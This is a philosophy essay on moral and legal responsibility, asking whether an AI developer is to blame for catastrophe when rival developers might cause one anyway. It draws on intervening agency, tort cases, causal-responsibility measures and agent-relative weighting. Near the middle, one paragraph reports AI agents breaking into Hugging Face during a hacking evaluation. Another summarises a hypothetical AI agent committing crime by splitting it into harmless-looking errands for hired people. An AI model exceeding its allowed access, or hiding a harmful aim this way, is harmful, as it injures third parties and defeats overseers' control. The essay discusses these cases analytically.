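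Hart and Honoré tried to ground the principle in the nature of human action. On their view, a free agent starts a new chain of causes, so nobody else causes what the agent does. Bazargan-Forward thinks that others, above all the legal philosopher Michael Moore, have sufficiently refuted this defence. Nearly everyone who believes in free will accepts that one person can influence another's free decision, for instance by changing what the other has reason to do. Only very radical views of freedom, such as those of Duns Scotus and Jean-Paul Sartre, rule this out. Michael Zimmerman also argued in 1985 that another agent's free choice doesn't in itself reduce the first agent's responsibility.

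D has especially weak grounds for relying on Hart and Honoré's view. The case for building assumes that D's presence changes what its rivals do, and so cuts the risk they pose from 20% to 5%. If D can influence rivals by building, it can also influence them by pausing. D can't take credit for the first effect and then hold the rivals wholly responsible for the second because they chose freely.

### Responsibility for another person's free act

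Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues that a person can be fully to blame for what another person freely does. He compares two cases. In *Testimony*, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered Omar's beloved and that Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, expecting with a probability of 0.8 that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar could resist his desire for revenge, but he freely decides to act on it and shoots Mouzone dead. In *Lone Killer*, Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, again with a 0.8 probability of killing him.

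Blomberg's argument starts from what Stringer directly controls. In *Testimony* he moves his lips and tongue, and in *Lone Killer* he bends a finger. What happens next depends on how Omar or the handgun responds. Stringer is to blame for the movement because he intended and foresaw that it would lead to Mouzone's death. The death comes about as he intended and foresaw in both cases, so he is fully to blame for the killing in both. Omar is fully to blame as well. "Fully" here means without excuse and in proportion to the badness intended, so two people can each be fully to blame for the same killing.

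Other philosophers think Stringer's responsibility requires a closer tie to Omar. For David Atenasio, Stringer must have authorised Omar to act for him. For Eric Wiland, Omar must have been taking direction from Stringer in some joint activity. On either view D isn't responsible for what its rivals do, because they are acting for themselves. On Blomberg's view it might be, but D differs from Stringer in two ways. First, Stringer intends the death, whereas D would do almost anything to prevent a catastrophe. Blomberg thinks recklessness or negligence can also make someone responsible for another's wrongdoing, though less than fully to blame. Second, Stringer does something to prompt Omar's act, and Blomberg sets aside cases in which someone merely fails to act. His argument therefore applies much better to a developer that hands its weights to a reckless rival than to one that stops training.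 It does rule out the general claim that the rival's free choice is enough to clear D.

Bazargan-Forward reverses the usual question by asking whether the intervening agent behaves worse because somebody else made the harm possible. In one of his cases, a construction company employee carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. The vandal wrongs the property's owners, and Bazargan-Forward argues that the vandal also wrongs the employee. The employee's carelessness would have caused no harm if the vandal had left the bulldozer alone. By taking it, the vandal uses the employee's mistake for an end that the employee rejects, and makes the employee liable to compensate the victims.

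In a second version, the employee forgets to lock the parking brake and a gale pushes the bulldozer into the property. The employee is just as careless and liable, but nobody has wronged him. The intervening cause doesn't make his conduct any better in either version. On Bazargan-Forward's argument, the vandal therefore has more to answer for, but the employee has no less.

Suppose D leaves its weights on a badly protected server and a rival steals them and builds a system that kills nearly everyone. The rival would have wronged both its victims and D, but D would still have been negligent. If D instead pauses, with good reason and without giving anyone the means to do harm, it resembles the employee much less. Bazargan-Forward is concerned with conduct that is wrong because of what it may enable, so D would first have to settle whether its pause was wrong, without relying on the rival's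 guilt.

A more moderate view is that each free choice between a contribution and a harm reduces the contributor's responsibility without removing it. Adam Hosein has defended a version of this view to explain why soldiers may kill enemy soldiers in defence but not the civilians who make their weapons. On his view, people are less responsible for a harm the further they are from it, especially when those in between act with full control of themselves. The decisions of politicians, commanders and soldiers all come between a munitions worker and a death, so the worker's responsibility may be too low to justify killing the worker.

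A reply published in 2020 tests this with a case in which ten people find a small fire in a house where the owner is trapped, and decide to make it bigger. In one version they stand in a line and pass logs along it, and only the last person throws them on the fire. In the other they stand in a circle and each throws logs on directly. If intervening choices diluted responsibility, the first person in the line would be much less responsible than the last, while everyone in the circle would be equally responsible. But it seems incredible that the owner's right to defend herself could depend on whether they stood in a line or a circle.

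The reply also describes a man who intends to tell the Nazi authorities where a Jewish woman is hiding. A desk officer, his superiors, the men who raid the house and those who run the trains must all act before she reaches the camp where she will die. These intervening decisions do not make the informer seem less responsible.

The same problem arises if D counts the decisions between its pause and a catastrophe. A rival's researchers, directors and investors may all have to approve the system, but D's responsibility can't shrink because one rival has an extra committee. But the examples of the fire and the informer don't show that D is as responsible as its rivals. The ten people want the fire to grow, the informer knows what the Nazis will do, and all of them do something to bring the harm about. D has no such aim, and it stops contributing when it pauses.

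### When a later choice breaks the chain in law

Courts don't always find that a later event relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, begins with direct causation, in which an unbroken series of physical events leads from someone's act to the harm. In the English case of *Smith*, a man stabbed another with a bayonet. Helpers dropped the victim twice on the way to the medical station, where the officer underestimated the wound and gave the wrong treatment. The court upheld the murder conviction because the victim was still bleeding from the stab wound when he died. In *Jordan*, a stabbing victim died in hospital eight days after admission. His wound had largely healed by then, and he died because doctors gave him a drug they knew he couldn't tolerate, so the stabbing no longer played any physical part in his death.

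Simester calls causation indirect when a contribution has to pass through other chains of events. The conditions for attributing indirect causation depend partly on moral considerations, and can legitimately differ between criminal law and tort law, which deals with compensation. He puts omissions in a third group. They matter because they fail to interrupt a chain that something else started, so an omission can't by itself be the intervening act that takes over responsibility from an earlier wrongdoer.

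Under this scheme, if a rival used D's published methods to train a successor to GPT-4, D would be at most an indirect cause of what the rival's system did. If D instead paused, that would be an omission, and the rival's system would be the direct cause of any harm. Simester also takes from Moore the idea that causal influence can fade. Someone who drops a ping-pong ball into a turbulent stream chooses where it starts, but where the stream divides further down, the currents determine which way it goes. D's early research may have affected today's systems in the same way. If it has little influence left, that is because many other things have happened since. This explanation doesn't require free choices to have any special power to cut off responsibility.

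Tort law also recognises duties to guard against other people's free choices. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), three officers were supervising young offenders who were working on an island. One night the officers went to bed and left the offenders unsupervised, and some of them took a yacht and damaged another. The Home Office argued that it couldn't be responsible for what the offenders had chosen to do. The House of Lords held that it could owe the damaged yacht's owners a duty of care, because the officers had control of the offenders and their supervision was supposed to prevent attempts to escape by boat. Lord Reid added that such an act must have been very likely, not just possible.

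The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law, has a similar rule. If the likelihood that another person will act in a certain way is part of what makes someone's conduct negligent, that act does not protect the negligent party from liability, even if it is deliberate and criminal. For example, someone whose job is to lock a door against burglars can't escape liability for leaving it unlocked by arguing that the burglar acted freely.

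These rules apply more to D's duties than to its pause. A developer that keeps dangerous weights has to protect them from thieves, so a thief's free choice doesn't excuse poor security. If D has promised governments that it will watch for dangerous behaviour by its rivals' systems, it has also taken on a duty to guard against those rivals. But D generally has no custody of its competitors. Unlike the officers on the island, who could have stopped the offenders by staying awake, D can influence its rivals only indirectly and with uncertain results.

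For an ordinary pause, the rival's free choice gives D some support, because the rival would be the main wrongdoer and D would not have made the catastrophe happen, just as Jim doesn't make Pedro shoot. But it doesn't entitle D to ignore the deaths in its reasoning. If D has supplied the means or taken on a duty to prevent their use, the rival's freedom gives D very little support.

### Counting the rival's choice once

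The rival's free choice can affect D's reasoning in two ways, which are easy to confuse. First, the rival might decide not to build, which makes a catastrophe less likely. Second, even if the rival is certain to build, the decision will be the rival's own. Kadish makes the first point when he says that harm becomes less probable if it depends on a second person acting.

The example's 20% already includes the first effect. If the 20% is an 80% chance that rivals keep building multiplied by a 25% chance of catastrophe, an adviser who says that it should count for less "because the rivals may not build" is multiplying by the 80% a second time. The same adviser ought to reduce the rivals' 5% risk if D builds, since that depends on their choices as well. Suppose for simplicity that the chance that rivals build is the same whatever D does. The table gives the results for a chance of 80% and for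 a chance of 60%. (In the second case the stipulated 20% would come from multiplying 60% by one in three.)

| | Total if D builds | Total if D pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' choices counted once | 10 + 5 = 15% | 20% |
| Counted twice, with an 80% chance that rivals build | 10 + 4 = 14% | 16% |
| Counted twice, with a 60% chance that rivals build | 10 + 3 = 13% | 12% |

In the second row, the mistake reduces the advantage of building from five points to two. In the third, it makes pausing look safer, although the actual risks haven't changed.

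Bazargan-Forward describes a case in which one person's act has a 95% chance of prompting a second person to respond and a 5% chance of prompting a third person to respond instead. The second person's response would carry a 95% chance of harm, and the third person's only 5%. The first person's act therefore creates a 90.25% chance of harm through the second person and a 0.25% chance through the third. (The paper misprints the latter as 0.0025%.) If the third person does respond, that response is far less risky than the first person's act was. Anyone who still thinks the third person's conduct is worse must have a reason other than the size of the risk.

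The 2020 reply to Hosein suggests that much of the appeal of intervening agency comes from foreseeability. A shop assistant who sells a gun later used in a robbery seems much less responsible than someone who lends a robber a gun for that purpose. Both robberies depend on the robber's free choice, but the assistant had far less reason to expect one. More choices also don't always make an outcome less likely. Four relay runners may be more likely to get a baton to the finish than one runner alone. The same is true of D's rivals when any one of them would be enough. If each of three rivals independently has a 50% chance of building, the chance that at least one builds is 87.5%.

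D can separate the two effects by imagining that its rivals are certain to build and that their systems would then have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk is the same as before, but none of it reflects doubt about what the rivals will decide. If D still thinks it should give their catastrophe less weight than its own, its reason must concern agency, not probability. How much less weight it should give depends on how D ranks the outcomes.

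### The AI system as an intervening agent

If D builds, it could try to use the same defence. An advanced AI system makes plans and decisions that nobody at D made for it. D might argue that when such a system kills people, the system is the intervening agent and D merely gave it the opportunity. The 10% risk from building would then depend on another agent's choice, as the 20% risk from pausing does.

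Current law gives D little support. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines an AI agent, a system that pursues goals with limited supervision, that commits a crime by hiring people through online labour platforms. The law treats the agent as software or property, with no legal personhood and no capacity for a guilty mind, so it can't be the free and informed second person Hart and Honoré meant. The people it hires may not qualify either. If the agent divides the crime into harmless-looking errands, they don't know what they are contributing to, so their choices aren't informed.

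A different defence appeals to the "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias used in 2004 for harms caused by machines whose behaviour their makers can neither predict nor control. The machine can't be responsible, and it seems unfair to blame the maker for something unforeseeable, so nobody is responsible. Krook thinks AI agents widen the gap, since a user, a developer and several agents may all have contributed to the harm. He proposes to close it partly by making developers liable without proof of fault (strict liability) for public harm and systemic risks. He thinks holding the AI itself responsible is impractical.

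D can't appeal to Matthias's gap in the example, because it has estimated a 10% chance that its system will cause a catastrophe. It may not know how the system would do it, but it can't call the result unforeseeable. Under the *Restatement* rule, D also can't treat the system's disastrous behaviour as an outside event, because the possibility that the system will act that way on its own is what makes building it risky.

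Even if future AI systems were agents, with intentions and some kind of freedom, Blomberg's argument suggests that D could still be to blame, because a second responsible agent doesn't clear the first. D's relation to its system would also be much closer than Stringer's to Omar, because D would have produced the system's values and abilities in training, while Stringer only told Omar something true. Blomberg lists conditions that together are enough for responsibility, and one is that people's values didn't come from manipulation that bypassed their reasoning. A system might fail that condition because of how D trained it. That wouldn't prove the system blameless, since Blomberg doesn't claim that every condition is necessary, but it would make the system a poor candidate for taking the blame from D. Woollard also doesn't exempt autonomous machines from rules against doing harm.

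Even if the defence succeeded, it would help D less than it appears to. A rival's system would also be an intervening agent, so a catastrophe after D paused would depend on both the rival's choice and its system's. If free choices like these reduced D's responsibility, D would still have more reason to discount that catastrophe than one caused by its own system.

The closest thing to a practical test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of the agents' hacking skills. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). He directed it at OpenAI, which had built the agents and was running them, though an inquiry doesn't establish legal liability and can't settle who deserves moral blame.

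## Sharing responsibility when any of several developers could cause the catastrophe

A developer that builds a dangerous system can say that if it doesn't, someone else will. The older chemist said much the same to George about the weapons laboratory. The developer may be predicting that it makes little difference to the risk. It may also be claiming, as an excuse, that it wouldn't be responsible for deaths that would have happened anyway, and that claim could be false even if the prediction is correct.

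In the example, the forecast is much less certain than the remark makes it sound. If D pauses, there is an 80% chance that nobody else causes a catastrophe. Suppose the risk from D's system is independent of the risk from a rival's system after a pause. D's system then kills nearly everyone in 10% of cases, but a rival's would have done so anyway in only a fifth of those, or 2% of all cases. In the other 8%, people would have survived if D had paused. The 2% figure would be higher if D and its rivals were likely to make the same technical mistake, and could rise as high as 10%.

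### One death, several causes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes two ways a death can have more than one would-be cause. In Case One, an example of simultaneous overdetermination, X and Y shoot Parfit at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. In Case Two, X tricks him into drinking a poison that would cause a painful death within minutes, but Y pre-empts X's act by killing Parfit painlessly before the poison takes effect.

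In both cases a second cause is already in place, whereas a mere rise in probability means only that one might turn up. A speeding driver who runs someone over can't claim to have pre-empted another driver just because the road is dangerous.

Extinction can happen only once, so the first system to cause it pre-empts any others that would have done so. Overdetermination would require two systems to act almost simultaneously, perhaps because their developers had copied the same flawed design. But D's rivals may not have finished their systems when D's system causes extinction, and those systems might have turned out to be harmless. So D is choosing between probabilities when it decides whether to build. If its system later kills everyone, D has pre-empted a rival only if that rival's system would have done the same.

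### Killers with a replacement waiting

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a case from Frances Howard-Snyder in which the killer would certainly have been replaced. Franz, an SS officer, tortures a prisoner to death, which is standard practice in the Gestapo. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his friend Hans would have done the same thing in the same way at the same time. Franz makes no difference to when or how the prisoner dies, but he clearly kills him. Howard-Snyder adds that Hans's availability does not make Franz's act any less wrong.

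In the other case, an assassin called Sassan is about to shoot Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, is watching and will shoot Victor himself if Sassan hesitates. Sassan knows this and that he could turn his gun on Baxter instead. He suppresses the thought and shoots Victor, who dies instantly.

Almost everyone would call Sassan the killer because he pulled the trigger and Victor died of the wound. Baxter's plans explain what would have happened otherwise, but they played no part in how Victor died. This is awkward for Jonathan Bennett, whose test counts the ways an agent could have behaved. Most of Sassan's alternatives would also have led to Victor's death, so the test classifies Sassan as allowing harm.

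Bennett replies that we need to explain why Victor died when he did, since most of Sassan's alternatives would have led to a later death. Howard-Snyder then changes the story so that Baxter's bullet would have killed Victor at the same moment. She also considers describing the outcome more narrowly, as Victor's being killed by Sassan, but that assumes the point in dispute. If the rivals were certain to cause the same deaths at the same time, Bennett's test would misclassify D in the same way. The other tests of doing harm depend on what D's system actually did.

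Sassan is still a poor model for D's motives, because he wants Victor dead. In a closer case, Sassan's shot would have a 75% chance of killing Victor, Baxter's would have a 100% chance, and Baxter would go home once Sassan had fired. (The ratio is the same as for D's 15% and 20%.) Sassan might then shoot for Victor's sake, which would give him some defence, but if Victor died, Sassan would still have killed him.

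### Glover on making no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in a 1975 essay, later translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). He begins with a scientist who agrees that his country would do better not to develop chemical weapons but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover notes that this reasoning could defend almost any evil act, since somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer. But he thinks anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will find it hard to refute.

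One version of the excuse is that each person's contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers with a story about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. They later come to feel that stealing lunches is wrong, so on the next raid each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so the bandits all believe they have done no harm, but the villagers have again lost all 10,000 beans. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, even if nobody could detect that fraction alone.

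This principle doesn't cover elections, in which a vote beyond the winning majority changes nothing. Extinction is more like an election than like the beans, because it either happens or it doesn't. But the principle does apply to D's smaller contributions to the race. If many published advances each take a few hours from the time available for safety work, D can't treat its own advances as harmless just because nobody would notice the loss of a few hours.

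When an act seems to make no difference, Glover looks for side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can do more useful research, influence colleagues and campaign against the weapons without appearing hypocritical. Influence can also build on itself in what Glover calls a spiral, as when a small party loses votes because it looks weak, and then looks weaker. A developer's exit might start a spiral among recruits or investors, though Glover admits it is hard to predict where one will begin. He also accepts that side effects won't always count against the job, since an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may do more good by taking it.

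Glover thinks it is self-indulgent to refuse just to keep one's hands clean if refusing would make things worse. He suspects that we admire people who refuse and then wrongly infer that refusing was the right choice. But his argument is about what to do, so it doesn't show that a scientist who takes the job has no responsibility for the weapons he makes.

### Parfit on harming together

Dividing responsibility equally, so that each of three developers answers for a third of the deaths, is a bad guide to action, as Parfit shows with a rescue case. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. Four people are ready to do this, and a fifth could either join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. The fifth should save the ten, because the miners will be saved anyway. If the fifth joins the four instead, the ten die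 and no more miners are saved. Yet equal shares make joining look better, because each of the five is then credited with saving twenty miners.

Parfit therefore holds that an act harms people only if they would have suffered less harm had the agent acted differently. On this view, D should ask how many more or fewer people will die if it builds, rather than how large its share of the deaths would be.

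The view has a surprising result in Case One. Neither gunman harms the victim, because the other shot would have killed him anyway. Parfit thinks it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. His solution is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The people who harm together are the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all behaving differently. (Without the word "smallest", the group could include Fred Astaire.)

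D would most like its own case to resemble Case Three. X has again given the victim a fatal poison. Y knows this, and can save another person's life only by doing something that will kill the victim immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should do it, and calls X "the real murderer". But Y's victim is certain to die within minutes anyway, whereas people have an 80% chance of surviving if D pauses.

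Parfit later changed his mind about joint harm. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he defended the view that only the consequences of individual acts matter. He wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is Not About the Worth of Mere Participation* suggests another explanation for the gunmen's wrongdoing. Each gunman may act wrongly because he is causally connected to the death, even though he makes no difference to it. This explanation needs an account of causes that make no difference.

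### A necessary element of a sufficient set

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed such an account, the NESS test. A condition is a cause of an outcome if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of conditions that actually held and together were enough to produce the outcome. To apply the test to D:

1. List the conditions that actually held, such as D's release of its system and the absence of any effective defence.
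2. Pick out a set of them that was enough to kill nearly everyone.
3. Remove D's release from the set. If what remains would not have been enough, D's release was a cause.

Suppose three developers, one of them D, release fatal systems at the same moment. D's release and the lack of a defence form a set that is sufficient for the catastrophe, and the set is not sufficient without the release. The set doesn't have to include the other two systems, so they don't prevent D's release from being a cause. The other two releases are causes for the same reason. Baxter, by contrast, never fires, so no shot of his can be part of any such set.

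*Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) uses the test to measure how much each person contributed to an outcome. The measure generalises an index of voting power and is scaled so that the contributions add up to one. Three developers with identical roles would therefore get a third each.

Braham and Van Hees also use the NESS test to decide who is responsible. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, they hold agents responsible for an outcome if they chose an act autonomously, the act was a NESS cause of the outcome, and they believed they had an alternative less likely to be such a cause. D appears to meet all three conditions if its system kills everyone. Building carried a 10% chance that D's system would be the cause, and pausing carried none. It doesn't matter on this account that pausing would have raised the total risk.

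But this result depends on leaving out failures to prevent harm. D's presence would have cut the rivals' risk from 20% to 5%, so its pause makes the difference in at least 15% of cases. If a pause can be part of a sufficient set, D is more likely to be a cause of catastrophe by pausing than by building. The NESS test therefore can't replace the distinction between doing and allowing. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) calls Braham and van Hees's account the most influential formal treatment of responsibility, but rejects their causal condition and objects to their use of game theory instead of causal models.

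### Counting the changes needed

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, base an agent's degree of responsibility on the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the agent's act. If that number is *k*, the degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1). If the act wasn't a cause, it is zero.

When three developers release fatal systems together, D's restraint would prevent the catastrophe only if both rivals also held back, so *k* is 2 and D's degree of responsibility is 1/3. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch, making the result 6–5, before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so *k* is 5 and each supporter's degree is 1/6.

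| Case | *k* | Chockler and Halpern's degree | Braham and van Hees's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote won 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Vote won 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| Three fatal systems released together | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility needn't add up to one. In the 6–5 election, each of the six people who voted for the winner has a degree of 1, so a degree isn't a share of a fixed total.

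Degrees of responsibility are harder to assign in cases of pre-emption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's degree of responsibility is zero. Suzy's is 1 if we may imagine that she doesn't throw and Billy's rock still misses. If we rule this out because Billy's aim is perfect, we have to imagine that he doesn't throw either, and her degree falls to 1/2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) likewise makes Suzy's degree depend on which imagined situations are allowed.

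Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected before acting. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one unknown rifle is loaded, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. We can calculate D's blame for building in the same way. If the developers' risks are independent, D's system has an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe that nobody else would have caused, for which D's degree of responsibility is 1. It has a 2% chance of pre-empting a catastrophe that a rival would have caused, for which D's degree of responsibility is 1/2 if we treat the rivals as one. D's degree of blame is then 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.09. Without any rivals it would be 0.10, so the rivals reduce D's blame only slightly.

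A low degree of responsibility doesn't make it permissible to build a dangerous system. If a fourth developer released a fatal system alongside the other three, the degree of each of those three would fall from 1/3 to 1/4, though nobody would be safer. If a low degree did make building permissible, a developer could gain permission by encouraging more companies to join the race. Chockler and Halpern warn that their definitions leave out an agent's intentions and alternatives, which moral judgement needs to consider. In a passage that McHugh (2020) quotes in *Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees say that degrees of responsibility also depend on initiative, authority, voluntariness and what people gain from the activity. A company that leads the field and profits from it could score highly on all of these even if its causal share were small.

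### What a replacement does change

Victims of a catastrophe can lose much less if another developer would soon have caused one anyway. If D's system kills eight billion people two years before a rival's would have, they lose 16 billion years of life in total, equivalent to 200 million lives of 80 years. That loss is enormous, but much smaller than if they would otherwise have lived out their lives. If the rival's system would have killed them on the same day, D's would not have made them worse off, but D would still have killed them, as Franz killed his prisoner.

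Timing also affects D's choice. Suppose people would otherwise live another 40 years on average, and any catastrophe after a pause would come two years later than one after building. Each person would then lose an average of 6 years of life if D builds (15% of 40) and 7.6 years if D pauses (20% of 38). Without the delay, the loss from pausing would be 8 years, and it would take a ten-year delay to reduce it to 6. People might also use the extra time to remove the danger, but D should already have allowed for that in estimating the 20%.

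### If every developer used the excuse

Suppose three developers release fatal systems together, and each says in its defense that the other two systems would have been enough to kill everyone. Each is right, but if this excuses one developer, it excuses all three, and nobody is responsible for eight billion deaths. The excuse works no better when one developer releases its system first. That developer can say that its rivals were close behind, and the rivals can say that they killed no one. If both defenses are accepted, nobody is responsible in this case either.

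Some theorists accept that responsibility can disappear in this way. Braham and van Hees cite Philip Pettit's "problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. Braham and van Hees think people are too quick to conclude that no individual is responsible. On their account, each of the three developers is responsible if it chose freely and believed it could have avoided being a cause.

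The problem with the excuse is that it would leave nobody answerable after the deaths, however fully we describe each developer's situation. The standard objection to asking what would happen if everyone did the same doesn't remove this problem, because it is an objection to universalising as a way of deciding what to do. As Glover explains, David Lyons argued that we have to describe the act fully. For D, the question would then be what happens if every developer builds whenever its refusal would change nothing, and the answer is the same as for D's act alone. Glover adds that ignoring how others will behave can be disastrous, for instance if a state disarms because it would be good if all states did.

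Whether the others would build anyway is also not fixed, because each developer's forecast that they will can help make it true. Parfit says that people who have done the best they could individually may still have failed to do what they ought. They should have asked whether they belonged to a group that could have done better, and persuaded it to do so if they could. On this view, if a developer builds because its rivals will, it has to try to persuade them to stop.

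Experts do expect developers to take responsibility. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 of them in late 2025. The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies the most responsibility for addressing AI risks. That is a judgement about who should prevent harm rather than who would be guilty of it, and it treats developers as a group. (Market experiments on replacement concern a different matter, which is whether people actually behave worse when they expect someone else to take their place.)

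A defender of building can accept all of this and reply that D's responsibility depends on what it did, while its reasons for acting depend on what it can change. If three developers couldn't influence one another, each might have no reason based on consequences to hold back, but each would still be answerable for the deaths. Similarly, D could be right to build because the total risk is lower if it does, and still be the killer if its own system failed.

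On this reply, D can still argue that building is the safer choice given what its rivals are likely to do, but it can't claim that they would take the blame if D's own system killed everyone. A critic will answer that being a killer is itself something D has reason to avoid. The strength of that reason depends on whether D should rank a catastrophe it causes as worse than an equal one caused by a rival.

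## Choosing an agent-relative or an agent-neutral ranking

An agent-neutral ranking puts building above pausing for D, because 15% is less than 20%. An agent-relative ranking can reverse that order, but only if it gives enough extra weight to a catastrophe that D itself causes.

### Nagel's and Parfit's versions

Thomas Nagel introduced the distinction in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), where he called agent-relative reasons "subjective" and agent-neutral ones "objective". He classified a reason by whether the principle behind it has to mention the person who has it, as in the earlier telephone call example. In his version, the principle always gives a reason to promote some event. He adopted Parfit's terms in 1986.

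Parfit defined an agent-relative reason a little differently, as one that may not be a reason for anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two definitions agree only if every reason is a reason to promote something. Suppose the fact that an act would be a violent assault is a reason not to do it. This principle doesn't mention the agent, so it is agent-neutral in form, yet it gives nobody a reason to reduce the number of assaults other people commit. D could accept a similar principle against building systems that might kill everyone. It would then refuse to build them even if it ranked its own catastrophe as no worse than a rival's.

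Philosophers disagree about what the agent-relative/agent-neutral distinction applies to. *Normative Reasons and the Agent-neutral/Relative Dichotomy* (Rønnow-Rasmussen 2009) notes that Nagel applied it to values, reasons and principles, and Parfit to whole theories. For D's purposes, it applies to rankings of outcomes. Hammerton calls such a ranking position-neutral if it doesn't depend on who is ranking, and position-relative if it does, for instance because the person ranking an outcome is also an agent in it.

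In 1970 Nagel also tried to prove that all reasons are objective, arguing that denying this leads to a kind of practical solipsism. He abandoned the argument after Nicholas Sturgeon raised objections. If it had worked, D would have had no choice between an agent-relative and an agent-neutral ranking.

### Putting weights on the two catastrophes

Let each percentage point of risk from a rival's system count as 1, and let *w* be the weight of a percentage point of risk from D's own system. Each option then has a score, and a lower score is better:

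- Building scores 10*w* + 5. The 10 is the risk from D's system and the 5 is the risk that rivals still pose.
- Pausing scores 20, all of it from rivals.

D prefers to pause when 10*w* + 5 is more than 20, that is, when *w* is above 1.5. On an agent-neutral ranking, *w* is 1 and the scores are the total risks.

The break-even value is 1.5, which is the 15 points of rivals' risk that building removes divided by the 10 points that D adds. It would double to 3 if D halved the risk from its own system. It would fall to 1.3 if D's pause had a 10% chance of stopping every rival and ending the danger, because pausing would then score 18.

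Only the ratio of the weights matters. If D counts a rival's catastrophe at half weight because the rival chose freely, it gets the same answer as it would by counting its own catastrophe double. A developer that makes both adjustments has set *w* at 4, and needs a separate reason for each adjustment.

So far the scores treat a pause as merely allowing harm. If D also removes a barrier, for instance by switching off defensive software on hospitals' computers, D may give extra weight, *e*, to the harm that follows. Rivals pose a 5% risk whatever D does, so those 5 points keep their weight of 1. The other 15 points appear only if D pauses, so pausing scores 5 + 15*e*, and D prefers to pause when *w* is greater than 1.5*e*.

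| *w* | *e* | Building | Pausing | D prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 20 | Building |
| 1.5 | 1 | 20 | 20 | Neither |
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 20 | Pausing |
| 2 | 1.5 | 25 | 27.5 | Building |
| 3 | 1.5 | 35 | 27.5 | Pausing |
| 3 | 3 | 35 | 50 | Building |

If D thinks taking down a barrier is as bad as doing harm, *e* equals *w* and building always scores lower, however high the weight. For an ordinary pause *e* should stay at or near 1, because D mostly stops supplying protection that it would have had to renew. (Strictly, *e* applies only to the 13 points that D's protection accounts for. The test is then *w* > 0.2 + 1.3*e*, which makes little difference.)

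It is hard to say what *w* should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a theory that gives an agent's own welfare ten times the weight of anyone else's, and objects that the figure of ten seems arbitrary. Any exact value of *w* would be open to the same objection, but D only needs to know whether *w* is above the break-even value.

Familiar cases give some guidance on how large *w* should be. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five (Kamm 2024 calls this case Transplant). If a weight explains this, it must be above 5. Doctors may leave a drug running in the dying patient who is allergic to it because that is slightly better for him, which suggests a weight close to 1. But the patient asked for the drug, and nobody asked D to build. A developer that accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing would therefore need a good argument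 for keeping *w* below 1.5. Its best argument is that the same people bear both risks, as in the patient's case.

### Constraints in the formula

An absolute constraint corresponds to an infinite *w*. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* treats an absolute constraint against lying the same way, using a ranking on which each agent assigns infinite disvalue to their own lies. With an infinite *w*, D would refuse to build a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, even if a rival's system were certain to cause one unless D built. (Whether a rule against harm should be this sensitive to small probabilities is a separate question.) With a finite *w*, D would build if pausing were dangerous enough. At *w* = 3, for example, it would build if the rivals' risk after a pause exceeded 35%.

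Even a very high *w* doesn't fully reproduce a constraint. Suppose D expects that if it pauses now, a new board will restart the work in two years and build a system with a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe. Building now would carry a 10% chance and make the later system unnecessary. A ranking that gives priority to minimising D's own catastrophes favours building now, but a constraint forbids it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the ranking has to be relative to the time of action as well as to the agent. D would then give extra weight only to what it does now. The entry doubts that this still counts as promoting outcomes in any interesting sense, since the only way to promote not building now is not to build now.

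### The paradox of deontology

In *Paradox of Deontology*, Hurley (2013) describes a person who can stop two others from each violating somebody's rights, but only by violating the rights of a third victim. Most people think she must not do it. In *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, Scheffler (1985) uses the term "agent-centred restriction" for a rule that forbids committing one wrong even to prevent several others of the same kind. He finds "a distinct air of paradox" in views that include such a rule, since if killing is forbidden because it is so bad, fewer killings ought to be better than more.

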